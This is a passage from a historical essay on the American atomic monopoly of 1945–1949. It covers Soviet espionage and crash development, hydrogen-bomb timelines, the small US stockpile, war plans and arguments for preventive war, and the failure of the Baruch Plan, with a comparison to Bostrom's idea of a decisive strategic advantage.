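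Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, the chief bomb designer, were under pressure to work fast and chose to copy the American design. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) calls the first Soviet bomb a "Sovietized" copy.

Burr, citing Holloway's history of the project, estimates that spying saved a year or two. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the spies' information on plutonium metallurgy alone saved months of trial and error. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that Soviet intelligence rather than Soviet physicists made the bomb. Both views can be right, since the physicists had to understand, check and build whatever the spies described. Without the spies, the Soviet test would probably have come in 1950 or 1951, which would have made the forecasts by Szilard, Bethe and Seitz about right. According to Gordin,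 none of the American forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage, not even those by Groves, who knew the most about it.

Stolen information did not make Soviet leaders hurry, however. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the government did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an account of Holloway's book, says that by 1945 Stalin and Beria knew a lot about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency, even just before the Trinity test. That May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

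Hiroshima led Stalin to make the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority two weeks later. The attack had shown that an atomic bomb works, and secrecy could not have hidden that from a rival. Steury calls this certainty an "incalculable advantage", because the Soviets could spend enormous sums without fearing that a bomb wouldn't work.

The American government also published the Smyth Report, an official account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth, within days of the bombings. The report left out the design of the bomb but described how the project had made plutonium and enriched uranium, so a rival could see which methods were worth trying. American analysts did not allow for this help either.

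Soviet physicists began atomic work at about the same time as the Americans. In 1941 Khariton and a colleague calculated, in an unpublished paper, that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* described a study in which the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, blamed the American surprise on the belief that Soviet work began after the war.

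### Stalin's priorities

Groves assumed that a country as damaged as the Soviet Union could not afford an atomic industry. The war had killed about 26 million of its people and wrecked its western regions. But in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Gordin writes that the state took labour and materials from an impoverished population, stripped factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and searched Central Asia for ore, while keeping a huge army. Stalin could do this without facing unrest at home. Groves had considered what the Soviet economy could manage in normal circumstances and had not allowed for such measures.

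British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and after the war Britain received half of the uranium shipped from the Congo. But in 1946 Congress largely cut off the exchange of atomic information, even with allies. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that the British government secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

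The British programme took five years and nine months from decision to test, while the Soviet crash programme took four years. Britain had better ore and scientists who had worked on the American project, but it was nearly bankrupt and still paying for troops around the world. A single comparison cannot separate these causes, but it suggests that how much a rival is willing to spend can matter more than how many of the leader's secrets it has.

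### A shorter lead in hydrogen bombs

A thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. The United States exploded the first large thermonuclear device, called Mike, in November 1952. Mike released the energy of more than 10 million tons of TNT, but it weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon.

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb made of alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It had less than a twentieth of Mike's power, but an aircraft could carry it. Bethe dismissed it as a boosted atomic bomb, because engineers could not scale the design up indefinitely. The Soviets tested a design like Mike's, in which an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel, in November 1955. The length of the American lead depends on which of these tests counts:

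| Milestone | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 months |
| First large thermonuclear explosion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| First test of a thermonuclear bomb that an aircraft could carry | Spring 1954 | August 1953 | None; the Soviets were more than 6 months ahead |
| First two-stage explosion | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |

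Wellerstein and Geist think politics affected which milestone Americans chose. Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, believed that Oppenheimer and others had wasted an American lead by delaying the work. A true Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953 would have supported his claim. Wellerstein and Geist also show that about a fifth of the Soviet bomb's energy came from fusion, the same share as in Mike, which weakens the argument that it wasn't a true hydrogen bomb.

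Even a three-year lead is shorter than the first one, and espionage explains less of the Soviet success this time. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the design they described did not work. The Soviet project became urgent when Truman announced in early 1950 that the United States would develop the weapon. Within a month, Stalin signed orders to develop a Soviet one. In a letter from November 1955, Kurchatov and colleagues told Soviet leaders that they suspected, but did not know, that the Americans had thought of the two-stage principle. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviet scientists had worked it out themselves.

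The American lead in numbers lasted much longer than either monopoly. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Its stockpile was about a tenth of the American one in 1954, and Holloway thinks the ratio stayed near that for most of the decade. Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

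Holloway also described a later study in which the main Russian weapons laboratory concluded that the United States could not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 atomic bombs it had in 1953. By 1957, the study found, it had about 5,000 weapons, including thermonuclear ones, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a "radioactive desert". By that estimate, the United States became able to destroy the Soviet Union after the monopoly had ended, when the Soviets already had hydrogen bombs.

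## How was the atomic monopoly used, and what limited its use?

The United States never had more than about 200 atomic bombs during its four-year monopoly, and for nearly three of those years it had fewer than 50. According to the Russian study, even about 1,000 would be too few to win a war.

### Bombs, crews and aircraft

The table gives two counts of the stockpile, one from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and one from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

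| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The counts probably differ because they refer to different times of year. The official figures for 1946 to 1948 match what the United States had in June. Each of Gartner's figures falls between one official figure and the next, as a count made in December would.

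These bombs were kept as parts and were slow to assemble. In exercises in early 1948, a team of 39 people needed two days to assemble one bomb. The armed forces had no assembly teams of their own in 1947. In March 1948, as the crisis over Berlin began, the only trained team was in the Pacific preparing for atomic tests. It was doubtful whether anyone could have assembled 20 bombs in a month.

The Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946 to fly long-range bombing missions, was also poorly prepared. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) reports that it had only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb in 1947. In January 1948 it had six trained atomic crews. A year later it had more than 120 modified bombers, but a B-29 could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so it needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa.

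The other option was a one-way mission, which would have put about 80% of Soviet targets within reach. The crew would crash-land somewhere remote and wait for rescue. General Earle Partridge thought this made economic sense, since a bomber cost much less than the bomb it carried. "Kiss them goodbye and let them go," he told colleagues in 1947. Someone in the 509th Bombardment Group, the only atomic unit, put up a poster of two airmen with long white beards still waiting for rescue in the Urals.

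Hardly anyone knew how few bombs there were. When General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of Air Force research, asked about the stockpile in April 1947, Groves answered that he forced himself to forget the numbers. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act, asked, "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reprints part of the speech. Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the true state of the stockpile in 1947, according to a witness in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002).

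War planners, who did not have the figures either, assumed there would be enough bombs. In January 1946 they wanted 196 for 20 Soviet cities, when the United States had nine at most. A 1947 plan called Broiler assigned 34 bombs to 24 cities, and its planners assumed at least 100 would be available. In spring 1948 an Air Force plan called Harrow required 50 bombs for 20 cities, about as many as the country had that summer. Trojan, in early 1949, raised the total to 133 bombs for 70 cities.

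The shortage had technical causes, including trouble with the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state. But General Kenneth Nichols, who succeeded Groves as head of the military's atomic weapons project, recalled a lack of urgency and a reluctance to stockpile a design that everyone knew was obsolete. Production sped up once there was a better design. Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test.

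### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In October 1948, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to six officers from the Army, Navy and Air Force under General Hubert Harmon. The committee's May 1949 report is the best evidence of how much the monopoly would have helped the United States in a war.

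*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack on 70 cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short.

The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It thought the bombing would confirm for most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers, and make them more willing to fight. It also thought the bombing would not seriously impair the Soviet army's ability to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The army would weaken only later, as it used up its fuel and equipment. The Soviet Union had just won a war that killed about ten times as many of its people as the committee's highest estimate for the bombing,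 so the prediction that it would fight on seems reasonable.

These results were also a best case, because the committee had orders to assume that every bomb would reach its target. Earlier planners had expected to lose up to 35% of the bombers. The Navy's chief, Admiral Louis Denfeld, doubted that unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences to targets whose positions nobody knew accurately. Denfeld had a motive to say this, because the Navy was competing with the Air Force for money, but Battle thinks it was close to the truth.

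The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the findings, though they noted that oil and some other industries would lose much more than 40%, and they regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion. Harmon's committee itself called the advantages of early use "transcending", because nothing else could do so much damage so fast and the attack would save Allied lives later in the war. But the Allies would still have a long war to fight, probably after losing most of Europe.

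### Threats and deployments

The United States first tried to use its atomic monopoly for peacetime gain within weeks of Hiroshima. In September 1945, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Battle relates that Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to stop stalling or "I am going to pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". He may have been joking. Molotov conceded nothing, and the conference ended without an agreement.

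Holloway's history of the Soviet project suggests why this failed. Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb as a threat and decided that the worst response would be to look frightened, so Soviet diplomats became more stubborn. Holloway also thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war. If he is right on both points, the monopoly discouraged Soviet attacks but made Soviet concessions harder to get. The first effect is hard to confirm because nobody knows whether an exhausted Soviet Union would have attacked anyone in those years if the bomb had not existed.

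The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin crisis. On 24 June 1948 the Soviets cut the rail and canal routes to western Berlin, which lay deep inside their zone of Germany. Truman would neither leave the city nor fight his way in. Britain and the United States supplied it by air, and in July Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to England. None could carry an atomic bomb, though newspapers assumed they were atomic bombers. LeMay, who then commanded the American air forces in Europe, later said that "they didn't have the capability of much of anything". Atomic-capable bombers did not come to England until July 1949, after the crisis was over.

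The Soviets never attacked the airlift, and they reopened the land routes in May 1949. The bombers may have made them more cautious, but the airlift explains the outcome better. It delivered about 2.5 million tons of supplies, although the Joint Chiefs had predicted in July 1948 that it could not be sustained. Stalin may also have known that the bombers were a bluff, because Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy at the British embassy in Washington, handled atomic matters there until 1948.

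The deployment did give the United States lasting access to airfields within range of the Soviet Union. Britain let the bombers in before the two governments had agreed on who would decide on their use. It spent the next few years trying to get a say in attacks that would start from its soil and make it a target.

### The break with Britain

Those talks went badly partly because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped American officials from telling the British much about the bomb. Congress passed the act without knowing that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed at Quebec in 1943 that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent.

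American officials who learned of this British veto wanted to end it and to get more uranium. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto and two years' share of Congolese ore in return for information on a limited list of topics that did not include weapons. *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes how the arrangement broke down over British plans to make plutonium and how the two countries negotiated again in the autumn of 1949. The exposure of Fuchs as a spy ended those talks in early 1950.

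So the United States got the ore and was free to act as it chose. But the act came too late to keep the bomb's secrets from the Soviets. Fuchs had already given them the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and he had left Los Alamos in June 1946, two months before Truman signed the act. It withheld from Britain much of what the Soviets already knew, and gave the British one more reason to build their own bomb.

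### The case for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should do far more with its monopoly while it lasted. They argued that war with the Soviet Union was likely sooner or later and would kill far fewer people if it came before the Soviets had atomic bombs. Groves made a version of this argument in January 1946, writing that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let only firm allies have atomic weapons and would destroy any other country's means of making them.

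*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online essay, quotes an account in which the mathematician John von Neumann also strongly supported preventive war around 1948, when he became a consultant to RAND. He had believed since the war that Soviet spies had many details of the bomb's design, so he thought a Soviet bomb was only a matter of time. His reasoning was better than that of the official forecasters, who did not account for espionage. It made the case for acting soon more urgent, but it did not show that an attack would work.

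The best-known advocate of preventive war was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, although people still argue about what he advocated. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, separates the possible positions. One is that the West should attack. Another is that it should threaten war unless the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy, believing they will probably give in. A harsher version is that it should make the same threat believing they will probably refuse.

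In Perkins's reading, Russell publicly held the milder view of the threat from 1945 to 1947. Russell said in a 1947 speech that the Soviet government would "highly probabl[y]" give way if the rest of the world insisted to the point of war. In September 1945 he had written to a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would never dream of advocating it.

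Russell grew less hopeful in 1948, after communists took over Czechoslovakia and the Soviets kept refusing international control. In a private letter that May, he still supported threatening war but no longer thought the Russians would yield without one. In November he told an audience at Westminster School that a war before the Soviets had the bomb would end fairly quickly in a Western victory. If Soviet policy did not change, he preferred such a war to a later one or to submission. Russell later denied having supported preventive war, and said he had forgotten the letter until its recipient published it in 1954.

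Perkins is right that a threat you expect to work differs morally from a plan to attack. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Russell admitted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Whether the threat was defensible therefore depends partly on how bad the war would have been. Russell assumed it would be short, but six months after the Westminster talk, Harmon's committee gave the Joint Chiefs good reasons to expect a long one.

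### How far Truman's government considered it

Perkins also writes that the Defense Department itself favoured the harsher policy from 1946 to 1950, and cites Broiler and Trojan as plans for surprise attacks. The evidence for this is weak. Harmon and colleagues, who had access to Trojan, describe it as a plan for a war that the Soviet Union or its satellites had started. The other American war plans of the period were also for such a war. Officers plan for many wars that their government has no intention of starting, and in this case little planning had been done. In late 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, admitted to a presidential commission that "there is no war plan".

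Some senior officers wanted permission to strike first. In June 1947 the board that had evaluated the Bikini atomic tests for the Joint Chiefs urged Congress to widen the legal definition of aggression to include another country's preparations for an atomic attack. The president could then have ordered a strike before the attack came. Congress did not act on the idea.

After a briefing in May 1948 on Halfmoon, the war plan that succeeded Broiler, Truman asked for an alternative that used no atomic weapons, because he thought that the world might outlaw them or that Americans might not accept their use. Forrestal stopped work on the alternative in July, during the Berlin crisis. In September Truman approved a policy that required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic bombs but left the decision to use them with the president.

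Truman's advisers considered preventive war most fully only after the monopoly had ended. NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, examined an attack on the Soviet Union as one of four possible courses. It rejected the idea because the Soviets would probably not surrender and could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and because many Americans would find an unprovoked attack morally repugnant. In a speech that August, the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, called for a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned his remarks. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

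### Why the United States held back

Historians have offered several explanations for this restraint. The explanations are hard to tell apart before 1949 because they all predict the same thing, but their predictions differ more for the next four years. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs to 1,169 between 1949 and 1953, while the Soviets still had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951.

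| Explanation | Prediction for 1949 to 1953 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too few bombs | More willingness to attack as the arsenal grows | Leaders talked more freely about using the bomb by 1953, but did not use it |
| Soviet armies could take Western Europe | Restraint until the West can defend Europe | The West was still outnumbered in 1953 and did not attack |
| Moral revulsion and civilian custody | Restraint however large the arsenal | No atomic attack, even during the Korean War |
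| Domestic politics | More willingness once Congress pays for rearmament | Military spending more than tripled after 1950, but no attack followed |
| Belief that time remained | A strong push for war after the Soviet test | More calls for preventive war, but the government chose to rearm |

The shortage of bombs explains why the United States could not have carried out an attack in 1946 or 1947. It explains less about what Truman wanted, because the small arsenal was partly a result of restraint. A government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have given priority to reactors, assembly teams and bombers, and Truman did not do so until 1948 at the earliest.

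Domestic politics explains much of this neglect. Voters wanted lower taxes and the troops brought home. Battle reports that in 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the coming budget year and calculated they needed $23.6 billion just to maintain their existing forces. Truman asked Congress for $14.2 billion, partly because he feared that visible rearmament might provoke the Soviets. The belief that a Soviet bomb was years away made these savings look safe.

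The Soviet army is an explanation for American restraint that fits the record over the whole period. In 1948, American planners estimated that the Soviet Union and its satellites had 250 divisions, against fewer than 20 in the West. Many of the Soviet divisions were well below full strength, but American leaders acted on this estimate. A war to protect the monopoly would probably have started with the loss of Western Europe, the countries the United States most wanted to protect. More bombs would not have prevented that loss unless they could stop an army on the move.

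There is evidence that moral feeling mattered to Truman, though it is harder to measure. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he stopped further atomic attacks and told his cabinet that he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. In July 1948 he refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs, and told advisers that the bomb was not a military weapon because it killed women and children. Civilian custody itself explains little of this restraint, since a president could have ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to hand the bombs over at any time. It mainly prevented an officer from using one without orders, a choice Truman did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to make. Hewlett and Duncan record that he allowed the first break in civilian custody during the Korean War.

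In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a shared sense that nobody may use nuclear weapons developed gradually after 1945 and was already affecting American decisions in Korea. In March 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, which suggests that it was constraining them. The theory explains less about the years of the monopoly, because by Tannenwald's own account the taboo was only starting to form. Moral restraint in those years came largely from the conscience of President Truman, who had used the bomb twice.

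The historian Marc Trachtenberg stresses military strength instead. His *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that many American officials after 1949 expected their nuclear lead to lose its value once the Soviets could devastate the United States. Although the remaining lead was largest in relative terms straight after the Soviet test, officials were very cautious in 1950 and 1951 because they thought the West would lose the first stage of a general war. They became more willing to take risks as rearmament took effect. In May 1953 Eisenhower's advisers backed a plan for a wider war in Korea, with atomic weapons, in case the truce talks failed.

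Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that weakness explains a good part of the earlier restraint, and that moral objections alone might not have prevented war if the United States had felt strong in 1948. Yet the United States did not start a preventive war even with a much larger arsenal. In September 1953, Eisenhower asked Dulles whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best possible moment, but his government formally rejected preventive war in late 1954. The Soviets had tested a thermonuclear weapon by then, so neither American strength nor moral objections alone can explain that decision.

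### Was the monopoly a decisive strategic advantage?

Bostrom uses the American atomic monopoly as an example in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that defines a decisive strategic advantage. In Dialogue Review's retelling, *Superintelligent takeover*, the United States could have built up its arsenal, threatened a nuclear attack, carried it out if necessary, and become the unchallengeable government of the world. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, Bostrom holds that the United States did have a decisive advantage, but that a war of conquest would have done too much moral, economic, political and human damage.

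In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), members of an online reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its atomic monopoly to dominate the world. One thought it might have done so by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. This commenter thought the Soviet Union would probably have responded by invading the rest of Europe.

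The records support the second commenter about the actual arsenal. The United States built seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, so it could not have resupplied quickly. Even in 1949, Harmon and colleagues did not expect destroying 70 Soviet cities to bring surrender. Bostrom defines a decisive advantage as one sufficient for world domination. The United States could not have defeated its main rival with this arsenal, so by that definition it did not have a decisive advantage during the monopoly.

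Bostrom's scenario starts with an all-out build-up, which the United States never tried. If Truman had ordered one in 1945 and had several hundred bombs by 1949, he might have won a war in the end, because the Soviets could do little damage to American factories. But the war could have lasted for years and ruined Europe, and the United States would then have had to occupy or police the largest country on Earth. Much of the disagreement arises because Bostrom's definition does not say how much loss and effort a victory may take before the advantage stops being "sufficient". One commenter pointed out that a government offered an even chance of world domination or destruction would probably decline, even if it had no moral objection.

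A more limited aim was to stop the Soviets from getting the bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the United States could have done this but chose not to use its advantage. The Air Force would first have had to find the reactors and laboratories. According to Battle, the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Its target folders relied heavily on old information, including interviews with former German and Japanese soldiers, and many of the listed targets were impossible to locate.

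## Why did the Baruch Plan not turn the monopoly into international control?

Another way to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb was for the United States to give up its monopoly in exchange for a treaty under which no country would have nuclear weapons. The United States proposed this in June 1946 in the Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it.

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. A month later the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission with 12 member countries. Byrnes set up a committee to prepare an American position, with Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, as chairman and Groves as a member. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants, including Oppenheimer and their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee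 Valley Authority, a government-owned power company.

### Why the consultants rejected inspection alone

The consultants unanimously rejected the idea they had started from, a treaty in which countries promised not to make bombs and let inspectors check. Their reasons are in the March 1946 document reproduced as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Making fuel for peaceful reactors and making explosive for bombs involve mostly the same steps. A country with its own mines and plants could therefore legally do most of the work for a bomb, and inspectors would have to catch the point at which it turned to weapons.

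Inspection would take many inspectors. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 for one diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. The inspectors would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want such an "immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research themselves might also fail to recognise a new method of making bomb material. Any country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

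Their solution was an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. The chapter on its functions, also on Atomic Archive, divides the field roughly as follows:

| Activity | Who would do it |
| --- | --- |
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority, which would own or lease every useful deposit |
| Enriching uranium and producing plutonium | The Authority, which would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford |
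| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Research reactors and, later, power reactors | Countries with a licence, using fuel leased from the Authority |
| Purifying radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry | Countries and private firms |

This would make cheating much easier to spot. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be illegal, and an inspector who found one would not have to work out what the ore was for. The Authority would also do research at the forefront of the field, so its staff would know what to look for.

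The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that no country could gain a large advantage by seizing the ones on its own soil. A seizure would also warn everyone else. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the House of Representatives, reports that the consultants thought the seizing country would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The others could use that year to attack it with conventional weapons or to start making bombs in the plants on their own territory.

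The plan relied in part on "denaturing" the leased fuel, which meant treating it so that nobody could use it in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this isn't possible. The licensed reactors would therefore have needed much closer monitoring than the consultants expected.

### Who would give up what first

The consultants had planned to say little about the transition from an American monopoly to international control, but Acheson's committee insisted that they address it. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger side, because it had kept a large army while the United States had sent most of its own home. Wu writes that the consultants were unhappy about this, because a schedule of stages would write distrust of the Soviet Union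 into the plan. They added one anyway, in general terms.

The last section of the report, on Atomic Archive, fixes only the first step of the transition, which is for the Authority to get control of raw materials everywhere. Countries would negotiate the timing of the United States' handover of its plants and bombs. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be in a "favorable position" because it would at least have its existing plants on its own soil.

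Soviet officials could read this too, since the State Department published the report. A typescript from early 1946, in the advocacy group ICAAD's online collection of nuclear documents, argues that giving the United Nations legal ownership of bomb plants that stayed in America would leave the threat to the Soviet Union unchanged, because nobody believed that the United States would leave the plants idle in a war.

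### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch as the American delegate largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for a report others had written, and he got Truman to approve several changes. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, under licence and inspection.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, including possessing a bomb and seizing one of the Authority's plants. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no country could veto. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such action. Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a long debate.

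Baruch's proposal to remove the veto over punishing violations reversed American policy. A year earlier the United States had wanted the veto, because its government would not let the United Nations send American troops to war without its consent. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues all opposed the change. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would be war, and the other powers could fight whether or not the Security Council approved. They seem right, which means Baruch was losing goodwill over a rule that would have made little difference in the one case he was worried about.

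The consultants had already proposed stages that began with raw materials, although people often blame Baruch for them as well. Baruch specified that the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only when the whole system of control and punishment was working.

Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, who criticised this order of events. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

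The two cards were worth more than Wallace could have known, because a survey of raw materials would have largely corrected the American forecasts and helped the Air Force find its targets.

### The Soviet counter-proposal and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the Baruch Plan's order. Countries would first sign a treaty that banned atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy them within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. A committee would then work out how to verify compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay.

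Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so each government was asking the other to give up its main asset first. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves admitted that banning the bomb in a first treaty would not guarantee a second treaty on control.

In July, Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in each part. In the autumn, a committee of scientists reported that it had found no technical reason why control could not work, but it deliberately did not consider politics.

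The Soviet Union changed its position on inspection during the debate, so Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is nearly, but not entirely, right that neither side moved for six months. Stalin's cables with Molotov, which Holloway reviews in Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show how this happened. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and Beria that their side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with its own inspectors, and Stalin agreed two days later.

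The Soviets later said they would accept periodic inspections of declared plants but no inspectors living in the country. They said almost nothing about how anyone would find secret plants.

On 30 December the commission approved a report based mainly on the American plan. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote did not secure its adoption, and Baruch and his staff resigned.

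The talks went on for almost three more years, partly because American allies did not want to be seen ending them. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the control body might take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans should have found out what this meant. In May 1948 the commission reported an impasse, and that summer the Soviet Union used its veto in the Security Council. A Soviet directive from November 1948, summarised in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, still described production quotas as useless without a ban. The General Assembly suspended the commission's work in November 1949, two months after Truman announced the Soviet test.

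### What the archives support

Historians have blamed Baruch's terms, Stalin's determination to have a bomb, American reluctance to give up the monopoly, and Soviet fear of inspectors and of being outvoted. All four played some part, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Baruch's terms were probably the least important reason the plan failed. His stand on the veto gave the Soviets an easy objection and let them avoid arguing about control itself. But Gromyko also called international ownership of atomic plants, the core of the consultants' original plan, "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". The Soviets would have rejected that plan even if a more tactful delegate had presented it.

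The case that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered is much stronger. He ordered the crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and did not slow it during the talks. Holloway concludes from the cables that Stalin and Molotov paid close attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations, but he does not conclude that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, so they needed an alternative to Baruch's plan that looked reasonable.

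Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This late recollection leaves two possible motives. Stalin may have wanted a bomb for its own sake, or because he didn't believe the American offer. The cables don't show which, since they deal mostly with the wording of proposals, and Stalin never had to respond to an offer in which the United States disarmed early.

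He had good reason to doubt the offer he did get. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The forecasts of a long monopoly made this easier, because they gave the administration little reason to trade the bomb away so soon.

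The Soviet fears were reasonable too. Inspectors could have located Soviet atomic sites for an American attack, and Stalin did not want foreigners travelling around the country in any case. Skobel'tsyn wrote that any international control body would probably be American in practice. The vote of ten to none suggests he was nearly right.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had so many causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. Success would probably have required a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides of roughly equal strength. The evidence fits this judgement, though there is much less of it on the Soviet side.

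### The follower's calculation

Even if Stalin had been willing to go without a bomb, he would have had to stop developing one and then trust the United States to disarm. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might prefer the deal, but the country that is ahead cannot prove in advance that it will keep its promise.

Some invented numbers show how much trust the deal required. Suppose that racing until it has as many bombs as the leader is worth 0 to the follower. Mutual disarmament is worth 2, and permanent inferiority, with the leader armed and the follower not, is worth −10. If p is the probability that the leader keeps its word, the follower should accept when

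2p − 10(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 10/12, or about 0.83. A follower that is 80% sure of the leader's honesty should still refuse, although it would much rather disarm than race.

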